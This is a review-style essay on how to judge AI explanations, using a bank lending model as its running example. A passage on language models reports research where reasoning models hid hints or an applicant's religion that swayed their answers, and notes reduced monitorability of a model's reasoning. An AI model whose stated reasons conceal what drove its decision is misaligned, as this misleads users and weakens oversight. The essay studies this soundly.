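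High feature agreement can also be misleading. With seven features and k = 5, any two lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Two random lists would average about 0.71.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things. A plain gradient shows how the output responds to a slight change in an input, while Integrated Gradients estimates how much the input contributed relative to a baseline. An applicant's debt may have contributed heavily to a refusal even though a slightly smaller debt would have changed nothing. In that case, both methods could be right. In line with this, the plain gradient agreed closely with a smoothed version of itself but disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients.

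In a second study, 25 participants from academia and industry each compared five pairs of explanations and chose which to rely on. In 68% of cases, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was offered, but chose a method that multiplies the gradient by the input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and about another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition.

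Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of participants resolved such disagreements in their daily work by arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve them. This figure is based on responses from 14 people. Seven followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no answer, and two used measures such as faithfulness scores.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more about them, with a setting that lets developers control the amount of disagreement. This could spare the bank's staff some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. It also doesn't help an auditor who has to assess a model that the bank has already trained. Choosing a method was still a problem in the 2026 survey, where respondents named 16 feature attribution methods and eight of the 34 had not known which to choose.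 They most often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented.

### What an agreement coefficient measures

To measure agreement between people, researchers have several raters judge the same explanations. The percentage of identical verdicts is a poor guide, because raters who pass almost everything will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. *MedTutor* (2026), which describes an AI system that produces teaching material for radiologists, gives the formula:

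α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two auditors each judge 100 explanations, pass 95 and fail 5, and give different verdicts on 8. D_o is 0.08. Two verdicts drawn at random from all 200 would differ about 9.5% of the time, so D_e is about 0.095 and alpha is about 0.16. If each auditor had passed 50 and failed 50, D_e would be about 0.5, and the same 8 differences would give an alpha of about 0.84.

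An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Researchers generally regard values above 0.80 as strong and values from 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable, according to *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), a study of emergency braking systems. Cohen's kappa similarly corrects for chance agreement between pairs of raters.

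Raters can agree most of the time and still produce a low coefficient. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), people judged whether chatbots had referred explicitly to a relationship with the user. They agreed 95.57% of the time, but alpha was only 0.101, which the paper attributes partly to alpha's sensitivity to unbalanced data. A regulator could get a similar result from competent auditors if nearly all of the bank's explanations were acceptable. The regulator would need to look at the raw percentage of agreement as well, and include enough bad explanations in the test.

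Experienced raters can disagree a great deal. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports on forecasters who rated the written reasoning behind other people's forecasts for usefulness and for how well it applied a set of forecasting guidelines. Across 850 pairs of raters with at least 100 cases in common, the average kappa on a five-point scale was 0.24. When the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, raters agreed 68.6% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.12, so simplifying the scale did not help. A bank's auditors might do no better with a simple choice between "sufficient" and "insufficient" if they were no clearer about what those words meant.

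### Which properties divide raters

How much raters agree varies widely with the property they are judging. Some of the studies below are about AI-written teaching texts, not explanations of an AI system's output.

In *EduIllustrate* (2026), 20 experts rated 30 AI-made lessons with diagrams. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026), five annotators rated explanations for 30 news claims. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports how much people agreed on which words justify a label, such as "positive review" or "hate speech". In the *MedTutor* study, two radiologists rated summaries, recommended papers and multiple-choice questions.

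| Study | Most agreement (alpha) | Least agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| *EduIllustrate* | logical coherence, and match between diagram and problem: at least 0.80 | visual consistency, and layout: about 0.30 |
| *Learning to Explain* | words that show sentiment: 0.84 | words that make a post hateful: 0.46 |
| *MedTutor* | one model's textbook summaries: 0.661 | quality of multiple-choice questions: 0.048 |
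| *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* | whether the explanation misleads: 0.36 | informativeness: 0.10; readability: 0.12; soundness: 0.13 |

Raters tend to agree more when they can point to something definite, such as a gap in an argument or the word "excellent". They agree very little about informativeness and readability, which depend on what the reader already knows and finds easy. But the experts also disagreed about page layout, which anyone can see, and *EduIllustrate* attributes this partly to poorly defined scoring categories. The news annotators agreed no better about soundness than about readability, even though soundness seems more objective.

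The coefficients also come from different tasks, so small differences between studies mean little. The high figure for sentiment may be partly due to the procedure, since two people checked words that a language model had already selected. This kind of agreement also concerns the plausibility of an explanation, not its faithfulness.

Raters who disagree about scores may still agree about which explanation is better. The fake news study reports that its annotators ranked the competing methods in a reasonably stable order even though their scores differed. Agreement on ranking is enough to choose between two explanation methods, but not to judge whether an explanation is sufficient. Two auditors may both prefer the bank's new explanation to its old one, even though one passes both and the other fails both.

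Averaging many people's ratings gives steadier results than relying on one person's. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) collected 2,004 sets of ratings of counterfactual explanations, about 24 for each explanation. Individuals agreed little with one another, and even the averages were only modestly reliable. An average can estimate how a group will receive an explanation, but it does not mean that the group's members agree.

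Participants in the counterfactual study rated five dimensions of quality, but a single underlying factor accounted for 74.1% of the variation in their ratings. They seem to have formed one general impression and repeated it for each question, much as Naveed and colleagues found with ratings of satisfaction and understandability. Splitting "Is it good?" into several questions will not produce separate judgements if each new question is equally vague.

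### Different purposes

People may disagree about an explanation because they want it for different purposes. In *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) describe a one-day workshop they held to bring such people together. They ran it with the Partnership on AI, an organisation whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups. Of the 33 participants, 15 developed machine-learning systems, nine worked in policy, six were legal experts and three were designers. Mixed groups of five or six tried to agree on a definition of explainability.

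The groups defined explainability differently. One group defined it as giving people a summary of how a model works so that they can verify that it serves its intended purpose. Another group's goal was to bring a person's idea of the model closer to its behaviour. A third group wanted people and models to make better decisions together than either could alone. All the definitions mentioned the context, the people concerned, a goal for the interaction and some kind of summary.

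People who share this vocabulary can still reach conflicting verdicts, because each definition implies a different test. For the bank, the first test would be whether an auditor can tell if the model meets its purpose, the second whether a reader can predict what the model will do, and the third whether loan officers make better decisions. An explanation could pass one test and fail the others. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that even researchers in the field had no consensus on how to evaluate an explanation.

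Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, measured how much an explanation's purpose affects which criteria matter. They asked 35 experts on explainable AI to rate the importance of 12 criteria for up to six purposes, such as improving a model, supporting a decision and auditing. Each expert considered one of five applications, including loan assessment. Another 32 people with investment experience, recruited online, rated the same criteria for an investment assistant. This group received training in what the criteria meant and did not rate them for the purpose of improving a model.

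Both groups rated faithfulness highest overall, averaging 4.30 and 4.38 out of 5. Ratings of other criteria changed with the explanation's purpose. The experts rated completeness 4.37 for auditing but only 3.11 for supporting a decision, and the investors' ratings fell from 4.19 to 3.59. The same people rated each purpose, so differences between people cannot explain the shift. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between applications.

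The two groups disagreed most clearly about personalisation, or fitting the explanation to the reader's needs and preferences. The experts rated it 2.94 for adjusting a system to one's own data, while the investors rated it 4.09. Liao and colleagues suggest that the groups may have understood the criterion differently or had different ideas of what is technically possible.

This study covers what people consider important in the abstract. Nobody judged an actual explanation, and the average of 4.30 does not show how closely the 35 experts agreed. The study does support stating a purpose before asking for a verdict.

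### Different knowledge

People with the same purpose can still notice different things. Sporsem and colleagues followed Norwegian clinicians who all wanted to recognise cerebral palsy early. The researchers watched one clinician see signs of the condition in a video of an infant when two others did not. She replayed the same ten-second passage three times, pointing at what she had noticed, until the other two said they saw it too. None of them put into words exactly what they had seen.

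The clinicians' demands on the AI tool changed as they used it. The clinicians could not say what explanations they would need when the developers first asked them. The developers then showed them predictions without explanations, always after the clinicians had decided on treatment. The first infant's predicted risk was 1%, which matched the clinicians' view, and nobody asked for an explanation. The second prediction was also 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried about the child, and one asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

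The developers watched the clinicians replay the disputed passage, then built a graph showing the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video. For the third infant, the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part, found a clenched fist, and judged it harmless in the absence of other signs. For the eighth infant, the model predicted a risk of 76%, although the clinicians thought the risk was low. One of them watched the video again and did another movement assessment. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

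The clinicians therefore discovered what they needed largely by disagreeing, first with the model and then with each other. A committee that wrote a criterion before using the system might have asked for technical details, as the developers had expected. But the graph shows where the predicted risk was high and not why, so the clenched fist may have had nothing to do with the prediction. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may project their own reasoning onto the model.

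The two colleagues seem to have had the criterion they needed but missed something in the video until it was replayed. They may also have deferred to a confident colleague. The researchers had no private ratings from before and after the replay, so they could not tell the two possibilities apart.

### Telling the causes apart

A third cause of disagreement is that the question uses undefined terms. Two auditors may have the same purpose and know the same facts, but one takes "informative" to mean that the explanation contains many facts, while the other takes it to mean that the explanation contains the important ones.

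*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) suggests that clearer questions help people agree. Three experts discussed every criterion and a few sample cases in a one-hour workshop. They then answered five to nine yes-or-no questions about each of 48 written responses, which concerned explanations of a model's predictions for two students. Their kappa was 0.71, far above the forecasters' 0.24. The paper attributes this to the workshop, but the study had no comparison group, so the difference could be due to the narrow questions, the discussion or the material itself.

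The evidence isolates the effect of purpose better than it separates the effects of what people know and how they interpret the criteria. When Liao and colleagues gave the same people different purposes, their ratings changed. In the rater studies, agreement was often low even though everyone had the same task, so differences in purpose probably don't explain all the disagreement. But a low alpha for soundness doesn't show whether the annotators knew different things about the news claims or meant different things by "sound".

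An experiment with the bank's auditors could help show why they disagree. Auditors would judge the same explanations independently, with or without a stated purpose, with or without the results of rerunning the model, and with either one general question or several precise ones. If agreement rose only among those who saw the rerun results, missing knowledge would be the likely cause. If it rose only with the precise questions, the regulator would need to rewrite its criterion. If it stayed low in every group, the auditors might understand the criterion and the facts but want different things from the bank.

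## Does a satisfying explanation show how the system works?

Suppose training led all the bank's auditors to agree that the explanation about repayments was satisfying. The regulator could learn something about the lending model from their approval only if satisfying explanations tend to leave readers with correct beliefs about it. Researchers have tested this by asking people how much they like an explanation and then measuring what they learned from it or did with it. The ratings often don't match the measurements. Explanations help most reliably when the reader can easily check the system's answer, which few lending decisions allow.

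### Liking, predicting and relying

Researchers usually measure approval with a questionnaire. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process. People who have worked with a system rate eight statements on a scale from 1 to 5. One is that they understand how the system works, and another, which directly concerns sufficiency, is that the explanation has sufficient detail. The other six are that the explanation is satisfying, seems complete, tells them how to use the system, serves their goals, shows how accurate the system is, and lets them judge when to trust it.

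To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of a US military research programme which statements belonged in it. Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The bad ones scored about 30% lower, though with so few raters the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Because the bad versions were sparse, contained irrelevant details and also got some facts wrong, the test could not show which flaw the raters had noticed. If they noticed only the sparseness, the scale might not penalise a detailed explanation that is false.

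Other questionnaires have similar weaknesses. The *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) notes that researchers had validated one alternative, the System Causability Scale, only in a small medical pilot. Adding questions about other qualities may not help, because satisfaction rose and fell with most of the other scores in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), as it did in the earlier rating studies.

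Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that good, satisfying explanations help users form a correct mental model, or picture, of how the system works. A correct mental model should then lead to appropriate trust and better decisions. They did not present satisfaction as proof of understanding. Each step needs its own measure, and the journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), treats them separately.

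A common way to test understanding is to have people predict the system's next output. The bank could show a loan officer the explanations for twenty past applications, then give her ten new applications and ask what the model will decide. A test of reliance measures whether she accepts the model's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. The table gives invented results for three loan officers who each handle 100 applications. The model's advice, to approve or refuse, is right for 80 of the 100.

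| Loan officer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Checks doubtful cases | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 88 |
| Distrusts the model | 50 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 68 |

An explanation that only increases trust would make the distrustful officer more accurate and the selective officer less accurate, but a trust rating would not show whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

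Good predictions do not prove that an explanation is faithful. If a model uses postcode, and applicants from one postcode tend to have heavy debts, an officer who wrongly believes that debt decides every case may still predict the model's decisions well. The test would have to include heavily indebted applicants from other postcodes to expose the mistake. A prediction test reveals only false beliefs that lead to wrong predictions on the chosen cases.

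### Explanations without content

In a 1978 study, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first with a few pages. When the person gave no reason, 60% agreed. That rose to 93% when the person said "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, and 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush. The empty reason had this effect only when the favour was small.

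In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted this experiment to a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten received no explanations, ten received real ones, and ten received placebic ones, which sound like reasons but carry no information. One placebic explanation read, "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

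Eight of the ten people given placebic explanations agreed that the scope and content of the explanations were "just right", as did eight of the ten given real ones. The median rating for trust in the algorithm was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did, even though the mother disliked it.

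Eiband and colleagues had only ten people in each group and reported their results without statistical tests. The agreement about scope is still striking because the participants were judging something very close to sufficiency. If the bank ran the same survey on its customers, it might conclude that a letter that gave no reasons was adequate.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment that measured what people learned. The researchers divided 189 people into three equal groups and asked them to choose at what age imaginary Americans should start claiming a state pension. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the best answer after each attempt, and then took a test on ten new cases without help.

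During practice, one group saw only the answers. A second group also saw placebic explanations, such as a statement that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The third saw informative explanations, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. The researchers wrote the informative explanations to match the calculator that supplied the answers.

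| Group | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanations | 3.05 |
| Informative explanations | 2.52 |

Participants given informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than those given placebic ones, by a modest half a year or so per answer, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Compared with no explanations, informative explanations significantly increased the bonuses participants earned but did not significantly reduce their average error.

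Approval gave some indication of performance. People who felt the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (correlation −0.39), as did those who thought the explanations had helped them (−0.32). Satisfaction with the agent had almost no relation to error (−0.07). People may have had some sense of how well they were doing, whatever explanations they had seen. For the bank, a customer's answer to "Do you know what to do next?" may be better evidence than an answer to "Are you satisfied?", although neither replaces a test.

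In both experiments, novices received explanations that were either informative or empty. An experienced auditor would probably notice an empty explanation more often. A false explanation with specific details is harder to recognise, and neither experiment tested one.

### Preferring the explanation that helps less

People may also prefer an explanation that makes them worse at noticing errors. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments with 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in each meal, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgments for half the meals by showing four pictures of similar meals, and for the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

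In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the system is supposed to support. Participants got 64% of the predictions right with either kind of explanation, but 62% of participants preferred the AI that showed similar meals.

In the second experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Eighteen worked without the AI, 19 saw only its answers, and 65 also saw explanations. This time 63% of those who saw explanations preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 68% found it more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the pictures and 48% with the lists. When it was right, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy.

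Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can judge a meal without reading the explanation. They may have found the ingredient lists demanding and accepted the AI's answer to avoid the work. In a third study, eight of 11 people who talked through their decisions preferred the pictures, as people had in the proxy task. Perhaps talking made them study the explanations. An auditor who carefully rates the bank's explanations could therefore reach a different verdict from a loan officer who has three minutes with a customer.

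The explanations helped overall. Participants were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% when they saw the AI's answers, and 74% when they also saw its explanations. But the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so on average people working with it were no more accurate than the AI by itself.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether people and an AI who were about equally accurate would do better together than either would alone. The tasks were judging whether reviews were positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. Working with the AI improved participants' results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

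In the meta-analysis *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Whether the AI supplied an explanation made no significant difference. Explanations may still help with some tasks, since an average over such different tasks can hide those cases.

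### When understanding is put to the test

People can also sincerely but mistakenly believe they know how something works until they have to give the details. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it in people without technical training who used a system that predicted whether borrowers would default.

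In a moderated study of 40 people and an unmoderated study of 107 crowd workers, participants used feature attributions for single predictions, shown in a spreadsheet-like display, to work out how the model behaved in general. When the researchers examined their understanding, participants lowered their estimates of how much they had understood.

An applicant who learns from the bank's explanation that repayments counted against her may easily conclude that the model always weighs repayments heavily, although a local explanation covers only cases like hers. Asking readers to predict a few decisions before they rate an explanation might reduce their overconfidence. But it would not give them the knowledge they lack, and some might only become less satisfied with a faithful explanation.

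### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models can produce a readable justification for almost any decision, and their training favours convincing ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises even the usual tests of plausibility, because ratings often don't account for whether the raters know the subject, and comparisons with human explanations don't account for the fact that several explanations may be valid. The paper recommends that domain experts validate the measures and that evaluations accept more than one good answer. These changes would improve tests of plausibility, but testing whether an explanation is faithful to how the system reached its decision requires a different kind of experiment.

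Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published such an experiment in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Chen, Benton and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to models that write out their reasoning before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint.

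Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The accounts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. A reader who judged the accounts by how detailed they were might have preferred the unfaithful ones.

These models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. A model can also use a simple hint without mentioning it, whereas it may have to write out the intermediate steps of a hard calculation. The result is most relevant to the bank when a single fact, such as an applicant's religion or postcode, changes a decision that the model could justify either way. In the lending experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, the model likewise seldom mentioned religion in its reasoning when religion had changed the decision.

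In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning that people can detect less about the model's behaviour by reading that reasoning. Monitorability differs from faithfulness, since a reader may spot misconduct even in an incomplete account. Still, the statement is a reason not to assume that written reasoning will become better evidence as models improve.

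Generated explanations also affect how much people rely on a model's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. When the model added an explanation, participants relied more on its answers, including the wrong ones. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Participants could check the sources, and they could notice a contradiction without knowing the subject.

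The form of an explanation may also matter. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) summarise a 2026 study by Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes that compared numerical and verbal explanations. Numerical explanations, such as how certain the system was, could help people identify errors. Verbal explanations made people rely on the system more, with a risk of over-reliance, and combining the two increased blind trust. The bank might therefore encourage such trust by adding a fluent paragraph to a useful confidence score.

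Persuasive explanations sway people in some studies but not in others. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) tested 162 people on a task whose answers were hard to assess. They trusted an unreliable system more when it gave potentially misleading explanations than when it gave only predictions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to trust their own intuition.

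The two studies differ in many ways, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. It may arise because people have opinions about songs and can disagree with a stated reason, while an applicant has no such intuition about how a model weighs postcodes.

### Five questions about one explanation

Because approval can rest on many things, Meske and colleagues separate five criteria for explanations produced with generative AI. They interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts, and drew the distinction because the experts worried about invented explanations. They call faithfulness "fidelity" and also apply that term to explanations that draw on documents rather than on a decision model. The table applies the criteria to the bank's letter.

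| Criterion | Question about the bank's letter | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does the reason make sense to the applicant? | Ask the applicant. |
| Fidelity | Did repayments decide the model's output? | Run experiments on the model. |
| Truthfulness | Do repayments really take up 45% of income? | Check the applicant's accounts. |
| Domain validity | Do lenders accept heavy debt as a ground for refusal? | Consult lending standards and experts. |
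| Actionability | Does the letter support a responsible, informed decision? | Test what applicants decide after reading it. |

A reader's satisfaction with an explanation is direct evidence only that the explanation seems plausible. The other criteria can also conflict. For example, the letter could faithfully report that the model relied on a figure the bank had entered incorrectly. Meske and colleagues point out that a good explanation may seem implausible at first because it challenges what the reader believes.

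An explanation can make sense to users without showing that the model's approach is valid in their field. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep specialists, every participant found the explanations completely understandable. But one suggested that the model prioritize increases in brainwave frequency, as professional guidelines recommend. The developers had not built the model around those guidelines.

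Meske and colleagues allow explanations to simplify the model but not to misrepresent it. The bank may omit minor factors if the rest is true of the model, and it may describe a factor roughly if it makes clear that the description is approximate. It must not name a reason that the model did not use. They would permit less simplification and require stricter checks when errors have more serious consequences. Domain experts and the organisation that uses the system would decide which factors an explanation must always include.

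The nurses showed no interest in how algorithms work. They wanted concrete examples and advice that sounded as if it came from a colleague. This is good evidence about what helps them during a shift, but they were not auditing a system. Six interviews with nurses are not enough to establish that people accountable for a decision can do without explanations that accurately reflect how the system works.

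The five criteria are conceptual distinctions, and Meske and colleagues did not test whether readers can judge them separately. The studies in which people gave nearly the same score to every quality suggest that five questionnaire items would not be enough to separate the criteria. The table's last column is more promising because it lists a different source of evidence for each criterion.

Judging whether an explanation is actionable requires someone to decide which actions should follow from it. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed 14 people in education and medicine and linked 12 categories of information to 60 actions. Designers can use this catalogue to predict what readers will do with an explanation, then test the prediction. The bank might predict that applicants will pay down debt before reapplying, but find that most go to another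 lender. Such a test could show that an explanation is useless, but not that a useful explanation is faithful to how the system works.

### When the reader can check the answer

Explanations may still improve decisions despite the mixed results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the system's answer. Finding the way out of a maze, for example, may take several minutes, but if the AI draws its proposed route, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

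*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five maze experiments with 731 people. Explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the mistake easy to see. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

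This account fits several other findings. Participants in the meal experiment could compare the AI's example pictures with the plate in front of them. People who received sources from a language model could look up the claim. The Norwegian clinicians used a graph of predicted risk to find the few seconds of video worth replaying, and could judge the infant's movements for themselves.

Easy checking depends on more than the explanation. People must be able to tell whether the answer is right from the information available. The explanation must make checking quicker than solving the problem from scratch, and make a wrong answer look different from a right one. Readers also need enough knowledge to notice the difference, and enough time and motivation to look. Buçinca and colleagues cite research by Green and Chen in which people decided most accurately when they made a preliminary decision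 before seeing the AI's recommendation. The bank could ask its loan officers to do the same, though this would take them some extra time.

Fok and Weld argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. Lending is largely one of these tasks. The loan officer can add up the applicant's repayments and confirm the 45% figure in a minute, but she cannot confirm that the applicant would default. That lies in the future, and if the bank refuses the loan, nobody will find out.

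If an officer cannot verify the model's answer, it is also harder to say what good reliance is. Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of grading it. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if she accepts advice that turns out right and rejects advice that turns out wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if she follows the model whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. An officer who knows that the model is usually more accurate than she is can reasonably follow it and still make some avoidable mistakes. To decide whether to follow it, she needs the model's record on similar cases more than an explanation of this one.

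Checking an answer also differs from checking an explanation of how the system reached it. The route out of the maze is correct if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, even if the drawn line does not show how the program found it. Similarly, an unfaithful explanation may help a loan officer find a mistake in the repayment figure, and the bank would be right to value that help.

The auditor has to do more than confirm the answer. The applicant's debts may justify this refusal even if the model based it on her postcode, and the next applicant from that postcode may have no debts. The auditor still has to run paired applications through the model to find out what it relied on.

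## Can a formal measure settle sufficiency?

An auditor who runs paired applications through the bank's model is already measuring something. The regulator could go further and replace the auditor's verdict with a program that scores every explanation the bank issues. An explanation would be sufficient if its score passed a published threshold.

A formal measure is attractive because human judgement has done badly. Raters often agree only a little more than they would by chance, their satisfaction reveals little about what they have learned, and many practitioners do not know how to check quality at all. A formula gives the same result to everyone who applies it to the same data. The regulator can publish it before the bank writes any letters, so the bank knows the test and applicants can appeal to it. A program can score every refusal, whereas an auditor has time only for a sample, and good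 prose does not raise the score. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) argue in *Explainability in Focus* that researchers should verify an explanation technically before they study how users receive it.

The plan depends on finding a formula that captures what makes an explanation sufficient. Researchers have proposed several.

### Reasons that guarantee the output

The strictest candidate measure comes from logic, where a sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth developed a theory of such reasons for models with yes-or-no inputs in *On the Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020).

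Suppose the bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and no past default, or if she has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower cannot. It refuses one applicant, who has a low income, a past default and no guarantor. The table shows the results of testing each of these facts alone and each pair.

| Facts held fixed | Could the model still approve? |
|---|---|
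| Low income | Yes, with a guarantor |
| Default | Yes, with a guarantor |
| No guarantor | Yes, with a high income and no default |
| Low income and default | Yes, with a guarantor |
| Low income and no guarantor | No |
| Default and no guarantor | No |

Only the last two pairs guarantee the refusal, so the applicant has two minimal sufficient reasons. Both are true and equally short, and the model gives no basis for preferring either. If the regulator required one minimal sufficient reason, the bank could choose either. If the bank told her only about her income and the missing guarantor, she might find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again because of the default.

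The bank could give her both. Darwiche and Hirth call the combination of all minimal sufficient reasons the complete reason, which here is "no guarantor, and either a low income or a default". That fits in a letter, but the number of reasons can grow very fast. If a model refuses anyone who shows at least 10 of 20 warning signs, an applicant who shows all 20 has 184,756 minimal sufficient reasons, each a set of ten signs. One sentence can summarise them because the rule is regular, but a model fitted to past loans may not allow such a summary.

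Checking the guarantee is also difficult. If a model has 200 yes-or-no inputs and the explanation fixes ten of them, the other 190 can take 2¹⁹⁰ combinations of values. Software can rule out many combinations at once, but no known method works quickly on every neural network. Because the guarantee must hold whatever the other features are, it also covers applicants who cannot exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The bank may have to cite extra features to exclude them.

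Anchors, a method introduced in 2018, relaxes the guarantee. It searches for a few conditions under which the model gives the same output for, say, 95% of similar inputs. This makes the search practical, but somebody has to choose the percentage and decide which inputs count as similar.

### Removing the cited features

Many models assign a probability to their output, and researchers can measure how far it falls when they remove part of the input. *ERASER* (2020), a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues for language models that point to the words behind their answers, uses two such scores. Let p(x) be the probability the model assigns to its output given the whole input x, and let R be the features the explanation cites.

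comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good, because removing features that mattered should weaken the prediction. The sufficiency score should be low, because it measures how far the prediction's probability falls when the model is given only the cited features. The name can mislead, since an explanation with a low score may still be insufficient for the reader's purpose.

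Suppose the bank's lending model gives an application a 0.90 probability of refusal. The table shows invented results for two explanations.

| Cited features | Refusal probability without them | Refusal probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayments and income | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Years in current job | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The scores favour the first explanation clearly, which nobody could have learned by reading the two letters.

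However, the result depends on what "remove" means. The model requires a value in every field, so the tester has to replace the removed facts with something. For the applicant with a low income, a default and no guarantor, removing "low income and no guarantor" leaves her default in place. Her refusal probability under the simple rule was 1.

| Replacement for the removed facts | New refusal probability | Comprehensiveness |
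|---|---|---|
| High income, no guarantor | 1 | 0 |
| Values from randomly chosen applicants, 10% of whom have a guarantor | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| High income, guarantor | 0 | 1 |

The same true reason receives the worst possible comprehensiveness score, a poor one or the best possible one, depending on the replacement. Its sufficiency score is a perfect 0 in all three cases. A low comprehensiveness score here partly reflects a real omission, since the explanation left out the default, which also supported the refusal. An auditor may want to penalise that omission, but an applicant looking for one thing to change may not mind it.

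Replacement can also create inputs unlike any in the model's training data, such as an application with a blank income field or a film review with the adjectives deleted. The probability may then fall because the input is strange, even if the removed feature was unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this by retraining image classifiers on the altered pictures, and found that several popular attribution methods identified important pixels no better than random selection. But the auditor needs to know about the model that refused the loan, and retraining produces a different one.

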